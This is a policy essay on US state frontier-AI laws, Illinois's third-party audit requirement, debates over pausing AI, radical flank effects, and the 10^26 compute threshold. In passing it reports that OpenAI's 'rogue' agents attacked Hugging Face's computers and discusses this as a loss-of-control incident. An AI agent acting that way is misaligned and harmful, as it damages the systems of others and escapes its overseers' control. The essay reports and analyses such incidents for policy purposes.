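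Kudon told a House hearing the opposite, that no company in the United States had accreditation to audit frontier models, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). Both men could be right, because some firms could do the work even though nobody had created an accreditation scheme. Wisor named Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC as likely auditors, along with research organisations such as METR, Transluce and Averi.

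Legislators' confidence in the auditors might explain why Illinois kept audits and California dropped them. The auditors' existence can't, because the four accounting firms and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, were all around long before 2025. Illinois legislators asked whether these organizations could do the job and found the answer acceptable. Even so, the amendments allowed another year for preparation, so legislators seem to have thought the trade was still immature. Didech's words also suggest that the auditors were a reason to keep the clause rather than the reason it was first included.

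### The laws available to copy

Illinois took most of its bill from the California and New York laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three states as nearly identical. Having existing text to copy helps explain how the legislature could pass a technical bill two weeks after announcing it. OpenAI's support for matching laws made copying even more attractive.

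It doesn't explain the audits, because neither law had them. Edly-Allen's other bill, SB 3312, is an unusually good test because it was almost exactly what California had enacted, and legislators did not advance it. SB 315 looks like a combination of SB 3312 and SB 3261, since it has the same title as the first, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and includes audits, as the second did.

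The audit clause may have had its own template in the discarded draft of SB 53. Under both, an outsider would check once a year whether a developer had substantially complied. The Secure AI Project worked on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so it could easily have carried the idea between states. That would fit Kingdon's account of ready proposals. But the shared wording is fairly natural for any compliance audit, so it does not prove borrowing.

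### Public opinion

Most Americans wanted AI regulation well before Illinois acted. In September 2025, the same month California's legislators dropped the audits, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project published a survey of American adults. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, reports that 97 percent of respondents agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations, and that 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

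Several later polls also found large majorities for regulation, but they came after the Illinois votes. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, between the House vote and Pritzker's signature. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In July, the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported on a survey in political battlegrounds that found overwhelming support for a federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test.

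These headline results concern rules, standards, an agency and an off switch, not outside audits. People who favour "rules" may also have quite different rules in mind. The off switch shows the risk of using polls to predict what will become law. In principle, 86 percent of likely voters supported one, and SB 1047 had a shutdown requirement, but CSIS found none in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. Legislators did revive the audit requirement, which pollsters had hardly asked about.

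Public support was already overwhelming in 2025, so it cannot by itself explain a change in 2026. It could still explain the change if voters had started to care more about the subject, but polls that ask whether people agree with a statement don't measure that. Public Citizen argues that attitudes had hardened in the last few years. There is some evidence that the companies noticed. Lehane told Politico that relatively strong safety rules could help stop or reverse growing public opposition to AI. Public opinion may therefore have influenced Illinois lawmakers partly through OpenAI's lobbyists.

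### The White House, from deregulation to the accord

President Trump began his second term in January 2025 by rescinding Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. That July his administration proposed limiting some federal funding for states with burdensome AI laws, and in December Trump ordered a task force to challenge such laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override them.

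CSIS dates the shift to April, when Anthropic restricted Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order to ensure that models with serious security implications were "proven safe" before release. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, as it already did for OpenAI and Anthropic.

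Trump was due to sign an order in the week of the Illinois Senate vote, but refused at the last minute. WIRED reports that he did not want to weaken America's competitive position. According to Transformer, the people around him disagreed. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, wanted little or no regulation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted stricter controls on models like Mythos, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, favoured voluntary previews for the government.

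The order appeared at the start of June, too late to influence the Illinois legislature. It set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare explains in "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026). The draft had mentioned 90 days. On 12 June the administration used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and Anthropic had to withdraw both until July. Federal policy could therefore be coercive even though the framework was voluntary.

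The promise that companies would hire auditors came in the accord of 29 September. Neither the order nor the export controls required it. By then, the rogue agents were public knowledge and several AI company heads had called for slower development. Republicans also faced midterm elections on 3 November and local anger over data centres. The Straits Times cites a nationwide Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

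The companies also gave up less by promising an audit than they would have a year earlier. Most of those that signed would probably face the Illinois audits from 2028 anyway, and OpenAI had spent the summer asking for a federal version.

### Which cause fits which event

| | Edly-Allen files the clause, February | Illinois passes it, May | Executive order, June | White House accord, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
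| Incidents and releases | Mythos came later | Mythos may have helped; the known hacks came later | Mythos is the best explanation | Agents' hacks are a likely cause |
| Company support | OpenAI had accepted audits only for child safety | Best explanation for the clause's survival | Little sign of it | Necessary, since the accord is voluntary |
| Auditing trade | Unclear | Made the clause defensible | Not relevant | Made the promise feasible |
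| Earlier laws and drafts | SB 53's draft is a possible source | Explains the rest of the bill | Not relevant | Illinois had set a precedent |
| Public opinion | Favourable, but not new | Favourable, but not new | Favourable, but not new | More pressing before an election |

The evidence that company support in May helped make mandatory audits acceptable is mostly a comparison between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 legislators removed audit requirements from two bills, and Transformer and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights both attribute the removal in New York to industry pressure. In 2026 the trade groups pressed at least as hard, but the two companies that legislators most associated with frontier AI did not join them. A Republican who wanted to support the bill could point out that the businesses it regulated had endorsed it.

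Illinois's smaller share of the AI industry may also have mattered. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI had been especially successful in shaping the California and New York laws through their governors, who worried about losing the AI economy. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so Pritzker had less to lose. If that was decisive, the companies' change of position mattered less than it appears, and audits could still fail in California. A California vote on requiring audits of frontier developers, with OpenAI and Anthropic in favour, would help show which factor mattered more.

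## Do radical proposals help or hurt moderate ones?

While Illinois legislators were working on audits, other people were asking governments to slow or stop AI development. Advocates of modest measures disagree about whether such demands help them. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for any increase or decrease in support for a movement's moderates that its radicals cause. Herbert Haines first studied it in the American civil rights movement, where donations to moderate organisations grew as more militant groups became prominent. His *Radical Flank Effects* treats radicalism as relative to an audience, so a state senator might find a pause in AI training radical even if the idea is familiar to an AI researcher.

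### The arguments on each side

Suppose the senator is deciding whether to back yearly audits of AI companies, and a campaign group has just demanded a ban on training more powerful models.

One argument is that the ban helps the audits by making them seem more reasonable to the senator than they would on their own. This requires that she has heard about the ban, judges a proposal partly by comparing it with others on the same subject, and sees audits as an alternative to a ban. If she sees them as the first step towards one, the comparison makes them look worse.

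Another argument is that radical proposals can bring out hidden support. Some people may already want a ban but keep quiet because they think few others agree or because they fear for their careers. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. Once a respected person speaks openly, others risk less by doing the same, and the senator may discover that people she trusts hold a view she had attributed to cranks. This only works if the hidden supporters exist, since a speech won't draw out people who are silent because they disagree.

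People who think radicals do harm point out that the senator has too little time to study every advocate's reasoning, so she looks for signs of credibility and consensus. If she thinks of everyone who worries about AI as one group, she may judge them all by the member she remembers best. In 2023 the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose demand was to "shut it all down", wrote in Time that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Some AI policy advocates blame him for making their own proposals sound unreasonable.

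Radicals may also provoke a backlash. A company might ignore an audit bill that costs it little, but a campaign to halt its business gives it a reason to hire lobbyists, who can then fight the audit bill too. This assumes the company would otherwise have stayed quiet, but the political committees that Greg Brockman helps fund campaigned against the RAISE Act's lead sponsor even though that act did not pause AI development. Opponents evidently mobilise against moderate bills as well, so it is hard to know how much of their effort radicals provoke.

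These effects can all happen at once, to different people. Someone who has worked on AI bills for three years can distinguish people who want AI audited from people who want it banned, and may find the contrast helpful. A legislator who has read one news story may not know that these are two groups.

### Small wins and large requests

Some people in AI policy think their colleagues rely too much on the image of the Overton window. Pushing on a real window rarely closes it, so the image makes it hard to see how a radical proposal could backfire. They observe that effective groups in Washington tend to look for small wins, which are good in themselves and leave less to ask for later. California's SB 53 could be an example, because it gave Illinois a disclosure law to copy and made adding audits a smaller step. But legislators can also stop after a small win, as they have so far in New York.

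Defenders of large demands often cite anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just heard. In the classic experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 among people who saw the 10 and 45 among those who saw the 65. Anchoring is among the best-replicated findings in psychology, but it concerns estimates of quantities. It could plausibly affect the maximum fine in an audit bill, but it is less clear how it would affect the decision to require audits at all.

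The door-in-the-face technique is a closer match. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo once. Half agreed, compared with 17 percent of students who were asked only about the zoo. Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the experiment in Germany more than 40 years later and got similar results.

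Two details of the 1975 work make it less encouraging for radicals. Students who heard the large request described but did not have to refuse it were only slightly more willing to go to the zoo, at 25 percent. In a second experiment, the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request. Cialdini and colleagues concluded that people comply because they feel they should return a concession. By this account, a campaigner who demands a pause and then settles for audits might gain something, but an organisation that only ever wanted audits should not benefit from someone else's demand for a pause, because it has conceded nothing.

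### Concealing beliefs and forgetting them

In a 2023 forum post, Leahy and Gabe, two campaigners for a halt to AI development, object to treating this as a question of tactics. They describe people who privately think AI progress should stop, decide this is politically impossible, and then publicly support something milder without mentioning what they really want. Leahy and Gabe call this lying, even if every statement is true, because it predictably leaves others with a false belief.

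Leahy and Gabe also think keeping quiet is bad strategy, because each person who does so makes the view look rarer and gives the next person a reason to keep quiet. In their words, people who complain of being trapped by the Overton window are the window themselves. They say officials and others had repeatedly told them that they were a minority even among people who worry about AI safety.

Their main example is the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards, and if necessary pause, as its models become more capable. The research organisation ARC had presented such policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. This fits the contrast argument, because the demand for a moratorium made the milder policy look sensible. Radicals may resent that supporters of the milder policy then used it to make a moratorium look extreme.

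Commenters on the post made two good objections. The first is that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign honestly for $15, as long as they don't hide their preference. Similarly, an advocate can tell a legislator that she would like a pause and that the audit bill is worth passing anyway. This is honest, though she may still lose some credibility. The second objection is that many of the people whom Leahy and Gabe accuse may simply disagree with them. A person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent might still think a halt would be a mistake.

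In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Holly Elmore, the organiser of PauseAI US, argues that advocates are too timid because they forget how far opinion has already moved. She suggests that people remember having been a bit more progressive than average but judge "progressive" by today's standards, which is why hardly anyone she knows recalls having opposed gay marriage in 2000. She says AI safety experts in Berkeley told her around 2023 that a pause was almost impossible and that talk of extinction was too weird for a mass movement. By June 2026, Mitt Romney, a former Republican presidential candidate, was calling the risk of extinction from AI the country's most urgent priority.

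Elmore is right that the experts underestimated how quickly the subject would become respectable. But her explanation relies on recollection, and she chooses examples that succeeded. Some radical ideas lose support, such as the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, which later state bills dropped. She also counts the export controls on Anthropic's models in June as a partial pause, but the controls did not stop Anthropic from working on new models.

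### Experiments on radical flanks

The best experimental evidence comes from Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate one, whose description was always the same. The researchers gave the first group either radical or moderate *demands* and either radical or moderate *tactics*.

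The first experiment concerned animal rights. The group with radical demands wanted to end all human use of animals for food, while the group with moderate demands wanted better conditions on farms. Radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks in animal blood, and moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins. The second experiment concerned climate change, and the researchers had registered its hypotheses in advance. The radical demand was to end the use of fossil fuels within a year, while the moderate demand was to phase out some uses over 15 years. Radical tactics included throwing stones at employees' cars.

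Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and, on a different scale, from 69.31 to 73.15 in the climate experiment. Both increases are about 0.14 of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to roughly the 56th. Participants also rated the moderate group as less radical after reading about the violent one, which is consistent with the contrast argument.

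Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. This matters for AI because people who want to slow or stop its development have mostly made radical demands through conventional tactics, such as letters, essays and peaceful marches. The closest comparison in the data is between a group with radical demands and one with moderate demands, both using moderate tactics. Support for the moderates was slightly higher after the radical demands (5.12 against 4.90, and 70.19 against 68.44), but differences that small could easily be chance.

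In the animal rights experiment, the radicals lost much more support than the moderates gained. Average support for the first group was 4.46 when its demands were moderate and 2.53 when they were radical, a drop about eight times as large as the gain that radical tactics brought to the moderates.

Simpson and colleagues also measured support for the wider cause, including climate policies, and found that radical tactics did not change it, even though they made the moderate organisation more popular. A group lobbying for an audit law needs votes for the law, so becoming more popular would help it less than the result suggests. The setting also favoured contrast effects, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, and no opponent told them that the groups were really the same.

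Researchers have also studied this outside the laboratory. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the British group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. Within two weeks, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. This test is more realistic than a laboratory experiment, but the researchers did not assign awareness at random, so people who were already warming to climate campaigns may have paid more attention to the protest.

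*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from experiments in which people read invented newspaper articles. In a British experiment on sustainable food at a university, with 485 participants, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In an American experiment on fracking, with 455 participants, it lowered support for the radicals instead. The American participants reacted more strongly if they already sympathised with the cause, so a radical flank may have the least effect on the legislators advocates most need to persuade.

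*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* provides direct evidence that radical tactics can also do harm. In three experiments, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and protests against Donald Trump, extreme tactics made people identify less with the movement and lowered support for its cause. The tactics included inflammatory rhetoric as well as blocked roads and damaged property. Yudkowsky's remark about airstrikes might count as inflammatory rhetoric, although he was describing what governments should do under a treaty, not calling for protesters to attack anything.

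The effect may also depend on how strong the radical group is. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper, argues that weak radical flanks help a movement by making its centre look moderate, while strong ones damage its credibility and provoke a backlash. Its examples include Hamas and the Industrial Workers of the World, so its cases are very different from open letters about AI.

There seems to be no published experiment on radical flanks in AI policy, though one would not be hard to design. A study modelled on the Schiffs' email experiment could send every state legislator the same description of an audit bill and also mention a campaign to ban superintelligence in a random half of the emails.

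### Calls to slow AI, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the first prominent call for a pause in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its open letter asked companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study based on interviews with signatories, found that they shared little beyond a belief that AI needed significant regulation. Andrew Barto, a signatory and pioneer of reinforcement learning, wanted strong rules for industry that would leave research alone. At least some people therefore signed a radical demand because they hoped for something more moderate.

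According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), some critics doubted the motives of prominent signatories of that year's open letters, pointing out that they ran AI companies and could have paused on their own. Nearly all critics complained that the letters neglected harms AI was already causing. So the letters also divided people who favoured regulation, which neither the contrast argument nor the backlash argument accounts for.

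In October 2025 the same institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The following month, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turned a similar demand into a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². The treaty's ban would therefore start at a hundredth of the computation at which Illinois begins requiring audits, 10²⁶ operations. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concede that the political will for this does not exist, but they want the text to be ready in case it appears.

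The next calls came from inside the industry. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to ask for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter with 1,171 signatures at one count and 1,324 at a later count quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their request was milder than the one in 2023. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

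Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and he proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The first step is a form of third-party verification, more intrusive than the yearly audits in Illinois. Amodei considers it necessary because otherwise nobody could tell whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace.

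Amodei's plan complicates the contrast argument because verification is its first step and makes the rest possible. A senator who hears about the plan can no longer treat verification as a harmless alternative to slowing AI down, and anyone who opposes a slowdown has a reason to oppose even audits that cost almost nothing.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The investor and writer Michael Parekh (2026) reports in a newsletter article, *AI*, that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one. Parekh adds that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and postponed the initial training of its next model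 by at least six weeks.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, attacked both essays. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) recounts that in September he asked why AI companies needed Washington's permission to slow down. The employees had already answered in their letter that any company or country that slows alone will fall behind those that don't. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Anthropic's own delays partly meet Sacks's objection, but the company waits 14 days while recommending 60 to 90, which also shows how far competition limits it.

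According to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules to suit itself. Critics who want more regulation are also suspicious. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a race between companies is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He does not think the industry should police itself.

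Much of this hostility is directed at the people who were asking. In June, Elmore had noticed that Sacks approved of a New York Times article saying that AI development should stop at once if the warnings of people like Amodei were true. She took his approval as a sign that opinion was moving towards a pause. Given what he said in September, Sacks was more likely challenging the companies to prove they believed their own warnings.

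Washington's first response to the companies was cool. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes their September appeals as running into political intransigence. Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) reported a month later that lawmakers had come to see AI leaders as a political liability. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) said Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Yet the White House accord, which promised external auditors, came 17 days after the September essay. The contrast argument predicts this order, with a large demand followed by agreement on a small one. But we would expect the same order if the summer's hacking incidents and the approaching election had pushed both Amodei and the White House to act.

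### Did the early calls cause the later ones?

Amodei denies that the campaigners of 2023 persuaded him. In September he wrote that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. An executive has an obvious interest in crediting evidence rather than activists, so his account needs some support from other sources.

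The dates suggest that advances in AI helped cause both the early and late calls for a slowdown. If the early calls had gradually won over the industry, its leaders should have started asking for a slowdown during 2024 and 2025, when campaigners were active and the incidents of 2026 had not yet happened. Anthropic's call came in June 2026, two months after it revealed Mythos. The employees' letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, though the organisers had probably begun collecting signatures before then. The 2023 letter also followed a new model.

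The hidden-preferences argument fits the employees better than it fits the 2023 campaigners. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. He wanted people to know that others shared their concern, which is what open dissent is supposed to achieve. But Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of evaluating models. He seems to have become more worried, rather than to have revealed a worry he already had.

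Amodei's writing shows signs of both. In a June essay, he said that earlier, modest policies had "felt like all that was possible" until evidence such as Mythos arrived. That sounds like the person Leahy and Gabe describe, who asks for what seems feasible instead of what he thinks is needed. But in September he said that a pause would have been pointless in 2023, which suggests that he really did disagree with that particular demand.

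The link between the employees' July letter and Amodei's September piece is stronger. He signed the letter, linked to it and echoed its title in his own. He borrowed much less from the earlier campaigns, because he rejects the halt that Scher and colleagues want. The 2023 letter is more likely to have influenced Britain, where Ian Hogarth, who had signed it, came to lead the government's AI taskforce. By then, though, Rishi Sunak had also heard about the risks from the heads of AI companies.

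## Why do some proposals keep their shape as they spread?

The demand to slow AI development changed as it passed from one group to the next. In March 2023 it was a call for a six-month halt to training, and by July 2026 it had become a request for tools that might make slowing down possible. Some other ideas have hardly changed. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and the same number appears in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

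Some proposals may keep their shape partly because they stand out from the alternatives, so people settle on them without agreeing to beforehand. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point, and many people in AI policy call it a Schelling point.

### Meeting without a plan

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each is trying to guess where the other will go, so they need a place obvious enough that each expects the other to think of it.

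Schelling tried puzzles like this on an informal sample of people. When he asked them to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two people picked at random from that group would have matched about 75 percent of the time. He also asked where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they had agreed on neither. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Which answer stands out depends on the people choosing. Schelling suspected that the station was popular because his respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut.

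People also chose the obvious option when the other could have earned them more. In one version, one player earned $3 and the other $2 if both chose heads, and the payments were swapped if both chose tails. Of the 22 people who would have earned more from tails, 15 chose heads.

Schelling thought the same pull operates when people can talk. Negotiators often settle on round numbers or on the terms of an earlier deal, even an irrelevant one. Someone who lowers a demand from 60 percent to 50 can stop there, but if they drop to 49, the other side will expect them to keep going. The stopping place may be arbitrary, but its defender can at least ask where else the two sides would stop.

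### Why "none" is easier to keep than "small"

Schelling's most important example was nuclear war. Some strategists of his time argued that a small nuclear weapon, accurately delivered, was just another kind of artillery. Schelling did not dispute the physics, but he argued that enemies who want to keep a war limited, and can hardly negotiate while fighting it, need a limit that both can recognise.

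The size of a nuclear weapon is a poor limit because it varies continuously. If one side uses a small weapon, the other cannot tell whether the limit is that size, twice that size or nothing at all. "No nuclear weapons" avoids the problem. Schelling made the same point about poison gas, which the armies did not use in the Second World War. "Some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, and the two sides had no good way to settle them.

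On this view, the limit holds because each side expects the other to observe it. A single use could do lasting damage to the limit, since neither side could then expect the other to abstain in the next war.

Schelling suggested a test in which people would each write down a limit on nuclear weapons, without conferring, and win a prize if they all wrote the same one. He predicted that people who chose simple limits would match others, and that those who chose elaborate ones would match few or none. He did not claim the test would prove which limits can survive a war.

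No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which fits his argument, though fear of retaliation would also explain it. Governments have also agreed on limits of degree when they could write them down. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, although 150 is no more natural a limit than 140. A law on AI is more like that treaty than like unwritten restraint in war, because a court can enforce an arbitrary number. Focal points should matter more before enactment, when scattered supporters have to back the same version of a proposal, and between governments that legislate separately.

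### Two states choose a threshold

Suppose two states are each drafting an AI law that will cover models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Each state is considering thresholds of 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations. Both would like to choose the same one, since companies prefer one rule to two, but the drafters do not talk to each other.

If each state chooses at random, the chance that both choose any particular number is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. There are three numbers to match on, so they match one time in three. Now suppose 10²⁶ is prominent, perhaps because a president once used it, and each state picks it with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The chance of a match is

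0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66

or 66 percent. With a third state, the chance that all three match falls to 51 percent, but it would be only 11 percent if they chose at random. Prominence becomes more valuable as more governments have to agree.

The example also shows how a number can survive when people think it is wrong. Suppose one state prefers 10²⁵, but has an 80 percent chance of matching if it picks 10²⁶ and a 10 percent chance if it picks 10²⁵. If it values a threshold only when it matches, it should pick 10²⁶ unless it values a match on 10²⁵ more than eight times as much as a match on 10²⁶. A state that also values having the right threshold when it stands alone will choose 10²⁵ on a weaker preference.

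Real legislators can read each other's laws, so the second state can copy the first instead of guessing. This is what Schelling meant by the pull of precedent.

### Proposals with adjustable terms

*Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, a 2024 forum post, applies the idea to policies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It compares the spread of a policy to the game of Telephone, in which a message changes as players whisper it down a line. "Shut it all down" survives retelling because someone who hears a garbled version can work out the original. "Shut it all down if models show unprompted deception" gets distorted because each person who passes it on can adjust what counts as deception, and will tend to do so in their own favor. A ban on training above some number of operations has the same weakness, according to the post, until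 the number becomes a focal point.

The post's own examples fit this rule badly. One of its four focal policies is effective accelerationism, a loose movement for building AI faster, even though the post says the movement seems to have no coherent set of goals. Another would allow only one organisation in the world to develop AGI, and the post predicts that governments will enforce this with a compute threshold, which is an adjustable term. "Shut it all down" also acquired adjustable terms when Scher and colleagues drafted it as a treaty, because they had to choose computing limits that another drafter could have set differently.

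A commenter on the post questioned the order of events, arguing that people usually take up an idea because it appeals to them and is easy to remember, and only later coordinate around it. If so, an idea's prominence is partly a result of its spread rather than the cause.

Audits are a harder test of the post's argument, because nearly everything about them is adjustable. Legislators have had to decide who pays the auditor, what standard applies, what the auditor can see and when the duty starts, and they have changed their minds about most of these. Audits still became law in Illinois and appeared in an accord with the president, while the shutdown, which the post treats as its clearest case, remains a slogan and a draft treaty. The post's argument does poorly here as a claim about which proposals succeed.

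It is more accurate as a claim about what happens to a proposal's content. The idea that someone outside the company should do the checking stayed the same from 2020 to 2026, but what they would check changed from compliance with the law in SB 1047 to the company's own protocol in SB 53. The White House accord left it vague. Changes to the terms do not always favour the companies, though. In Illinois, senators tightened the rules on who may act as an auditor.

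Adjustable terms probably helped the Illinois bill. Its supporters could move the deadline by a year to satisfy a doubtful colleague and still have an audit law. People who want everything shut down have much less room to compromise.

### How 10²⁶ became the standard number

Biden's order required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data. Both thresholds were provisional, and the Commerce Department was supposed to define better criteria. The main threshold was about five times the computation used to train GPT-4, the leading model of the time, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

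By the time President Trump rescinded the order, California's SB 1047 had already combined the order's provisional number with a training-cost test of $100 million. SB 53 kept the number but dropped the cost test. New York and Illinois then adopted the number too, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DWT.

Legislators raised the revenue threshold fivefold between SB 53's July 2025 draft and the enacted laws, but they did not change the compute threshold in the same laws.

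This is what we would expect if 10²⁶ was a focal point. It had a president's signature behind it, and it is a round number, which people tend to settle on. When Schelling asked 41 people to name an amount of money that others would also name, all but three chose a power of ten. But companies may simply have had more reason to fight over the revenue threshold, which decided which of them had to pay for compliance. In 2025 the compute threshold probably excluded few companies that anybody wanted to regulate. New York and Illinois also copied much of California's text, so the number would have spread even if it wasn't a focal point.

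### Which companies and models the number misses

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This made the number look much less suitable. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post from the next day, quotes the company's statement that many used "considerably less". It also reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. This matters legally because California's definition also counts training after the original run.

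The state laws may still cover Anthropic. The compute threshold defines a frontier model, and a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, just one. Kaplan wrote "most", not "all", and Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having exceeded the threshold. If either did, Anthropic is a large frontier developer and will need an auditor in Illinois from 2028.

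The gap is in what the company must then do. It must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, and the laws define catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. A Claude model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations could be among the most capable in the world without being a frontier model under these laws. The Illinois auditor would have little reason to ask about it unless Anthropic's own framework covered it. A rival with $2 billion in revenue whose best model used the same amount of computation would not be a frontier developer, so it would have no obligations to the state under these laws.

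Better training methods will make this more common. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 cut the computation needed to train an equally capable model to about a third. A model that used to take 3 × 10²⁶ operations would now take 10²⁶. The laws apply only *above* 10²⁶, so they would no longer cover it.

### The argument over a lower number

Anthropic wants to lower the threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He expects the lower number to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for sincerity, since the rule it is asking for would likely cover more of its own models, but the heavier burden would fall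 on smaller competitors that the laws don't cover now.

McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its models carried out the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But a lower threshold might not have been enough, because SB 53, as passed in 2025, generally treats a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and this attack was on a company's computers.

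A threshold of 10²⁵ operations has a precedent in the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses systemic risk. It is also the next power of ten below 10²⁶, so someone who gives up on 10²⁶ has a recognisable number to settle on. A threshold of 4 × 10²⁵ might fit the evidence better, but it would be harder to defend against proposals for 3 × 10²⁵ or 5 × 10²⁵.

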